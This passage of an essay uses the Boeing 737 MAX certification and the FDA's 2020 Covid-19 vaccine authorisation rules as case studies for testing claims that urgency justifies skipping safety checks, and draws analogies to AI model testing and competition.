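The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a contract under which Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX if regulators required simulator training. If the requirement had applied to 300 aircraft, Boeing would have owed Southwest $300 million.

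The MAX had software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilot. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered it on a Lion Air flight, which crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed after six minutes, killing all 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

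The committee blamed both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the main factors included production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Boeing concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots and that schedule pressure was "visible to all Boeing employees" on the programme.

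Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan. Its finding about schedule pressure relies on whistleblowers, so a reader may want other evidence for it. The concealment is better established, because Boeing admitted in a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Boeing responded to the report that it had learned hard lessons from the crashes and its own mistakes, had cooperated fully with the committee and was strengthening its safety culture.

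#### Which checks apply

Boeing really was behind a strong rival, so an outsider who checked only whether Airbus was close would have found nothing wrong. Checking how much time the training would have taken is more useful. Simulator training takes pilots hours or days, and airlines can do much of it while the manufacturer is still building their planes, so requiring it would have had little effect on how soon Boeing could finish the MAX. Competition gave Boeing a commercial reason to avoid the training, because it would have made the plane more expensive to operate and harder to sell.

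Boeing's claim also resembles safety-washing, because the company told customers and regulators that the MAX was similar enough to the older 737 for pilots to fly it safely without simulator training. Asking which version of the software the testers used would have exposed a serious problem. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to work at low speeds as well as high ones, but the FAA officials who were deciding on training still believed it worked only at high speeds, so they approved the training for a version that no longer existed.

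An outsider couldn't have asked that question about MCAS before the first crash, because almost nobody outside Boeing and the FAA had heard of it. The Southwest clause was also secret. But a journalist could have known that the FAA relied on Boeing employees for some of its checking. The right question was whether anyone without a stake in the answer had decided that simulator training was unnecessary. Pilots and the public learned about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, and airlines kept flying the MAX for more than four months. During that time, the claim that pilots needed no more training was much easier to challenge.

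Simulator training might not have prevented the crashes. Pilots who had practised an MCAS failure would have had a better chance, but the main defect was software that relied on a single sensor. But arguing for the training would have forced Boeing to explain what pilots needed to practise. In January 2020 Boeing itself recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

The break-even test shows why skipping the training may have looked reasonable inside Boeing. Suppose skipping it saved the company $300 million, and a disaster would cost it $10 billion. Skipping would pay if it raised the chance of a disaster by less than 3 percentage points, and managers who trusted their engineers might have expected a far smaller increase. This calculation leaves out the harm to passengers. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) puts Boeing's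 losses at billions of dollars, so the decision probably turned out badly even for the company.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

The claim that a Covid-19 vaccine was urgently needed in 2020 was true. By October the virus had killed more than 200,000 Americans, and each week without a vaccine meant more deaths. Anyone could check this in published figures without relying on a company that wanted to sell vaccines.

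Drug companies saved time mainly by overlapping steps they normally do in order. A company usually finishes a small trial and studies the results before starting a larger one, and builds up production after the vaccine has been shown to work. In 2020 companies began large trials as soon as early results looked safe enough, and produced doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The American government paid for much of this early production. If a vaccine had failed, the companies would have thrown the doses away, so the main risk was financial.

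They didn't make the final trials small. Pfizer planned to enrol 30,000 people and raised this to 44,000 in September, according to Roll Call, while Moderna's trial had about 30,000. Size matters because a small trial can easily miss a rare side effect. If the side effect strikes a share p of people, the chance that at least one of n vaccinated volunteers has it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table compares 3,000 vaccinated people with 22,000. The regulator wanted safety data on a minimum of roughly 3,000, and Pfizer planned to give the vaccine to 22,000, half of its planned volunteers.

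| How common the side effect is | Chance of at least one case in 3,000 | Chance of at least one case in 22,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 89% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 20% |

Even the larger trial would probably miss the rarest side effects, and a single case wouldn't prove that the vaccine had caused it. Doctors identified a rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, only in 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated. Regulators therefore have to keep watching for side effects after approval, and AI models that were tested for only a few weeks also need monitoring after release.

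#### The two-month rule

On 6 October 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its conditions for emergency authorisation of Covid-19 vaccines. Companies had to follow at least half of their volunteers for at least two months after the last dose. According to KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020), the agency also wanted at least five severe cases of Covid-19 among volunteers who had received a placebo. Without such cases, a trial couldn't show whether the vaccine prevented severe illness.

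The rule made an authorised vaccine very unlikely before the presidential election on 3 November. Pfizer's large trial had started in late July, so only people who joined at the start could reach two months of follow-up by late October. The company was still enrolling thousands in September. An outsider could see from these dates alone that a promise of an authorised vaccine before the election conflicted with the rule.

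RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) describes reports that the White House had blocked the guidance. Two administration officials denied this to NPR, saying the guidance had simply gone through review. Pharm Exec's *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization* (2020) attributes a delay of several weeks to opposition from the administration. Whichever account is right, the FDA kept the requirement. Hours before publishing the guidance, it disclosed some of the same advice in papers for a meeting of its outside advisers, which would have made the requirement hard to withdraw quietly.

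Drug companies supported clear standards, although these delayed their own sales. The rule applied to all of them, so no company could gain by following its volunteers for a shorter time. The companies also needed people to accept the vaccine. Krause and Gruber (2020) argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that confidence in a vaccine would depend partly on how long companies had followed the volunteers. According to FDA slides, the agency's advisers expected the speed of development to make some people hesitate. Even if the vaccine was perfectly safe, dropping the follow-up could have caused deaths by leading enough people to refuse vaccination.

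Critics can fairly object that people died while the FDA waited, but the delay was much shorter than two months because the follow-up overlapped with the wait for results. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had the required safety data. The rule may have added only about 11 days after the results, although Pfizer might have applied earlier under a looser rule. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December.

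Some people thought the rule was too weak. Sheldon Toubman, the consumer representative among the FDA's advisers, asked, "Isn't two months a little short?" The World Health Organization recommended three, according to RAPS's *FDA's COVID-19 vaccine adcomm raises questions*. The FDA had to judge how much delay the additional safety information was worth, and it did so publicly, where people on both sides could argue with its decision.

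News reports could also make the rule sound months slower than it was. CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election* reported that monitoring had to last at least two months after the final trials were complete. But in the FDA sentence it quoted, the two months began when volunteers had received all their doses, which was much earlier.

Someone applying the checks to the Covid-19 vaccines would have found that the urgency was real, but that time could be saved without dropping a trial. Governments and companies could spend money on doing stages of the work at the same time. An AI developer does something similar when it invites testers in before a model is finished.

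### The limits of these comparisons

These three cases can show that the checks are usable and that specific mistakes happen, but not how often claims of urgency are false. The first two are famous partly because they ended in embarrassment or disaster, and a list of famous mistakes will make urgency look suspicious. People also make mistakes in the other direction. Kaplan describes a head of US naval intelligence who refused for years to accept that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

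In the missile gap case, the same 1961 estimate that lowered the number of Soviet ICBMs also reported 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of America's European allies. A West German minister who worried about Soviet missiles was right to do so, but an American who heard him might have drawn the wrong conclusion about ICBMs.

Hindsight also makes the right answer look easier than it was. It is now obvious that six tests were too few for 100 missiles, but in 1958 an analyst had to decide how long to wait for more tests. Eisenhower deserves credit for his judgement because he had investigated the earlier false alarm, and he would have deserved some of it even if the Soviet Union had secretly built 200 launchers.

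A trained AI model is harder to observe than a missile launcher, because it fits on a few disks, while a launcher takes up enough land for a satellite to photograph. But anyone can test a Chinese model once it is available, and American analysts never got to test a Soviet missile. Current estimates of the AI lead are therefore better supported than the 1959 estimates of Soviet missiles were, except for models that companies or governments keep secret.

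Regulators could ground the MAX in a few days because they knew where every plane was. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers almost as quickly, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Vaccine regulators also had decades of experience with trials in which half the volunteers get a placebo and doctors count who falls ill. AI testers don't yet agree on an equivalent measure of whether a model is safe. Skipping a vaccine test also wouldn't have changed how the virus behaved, whereas an AI company that skips a safety test may lead its competitors to do the same.
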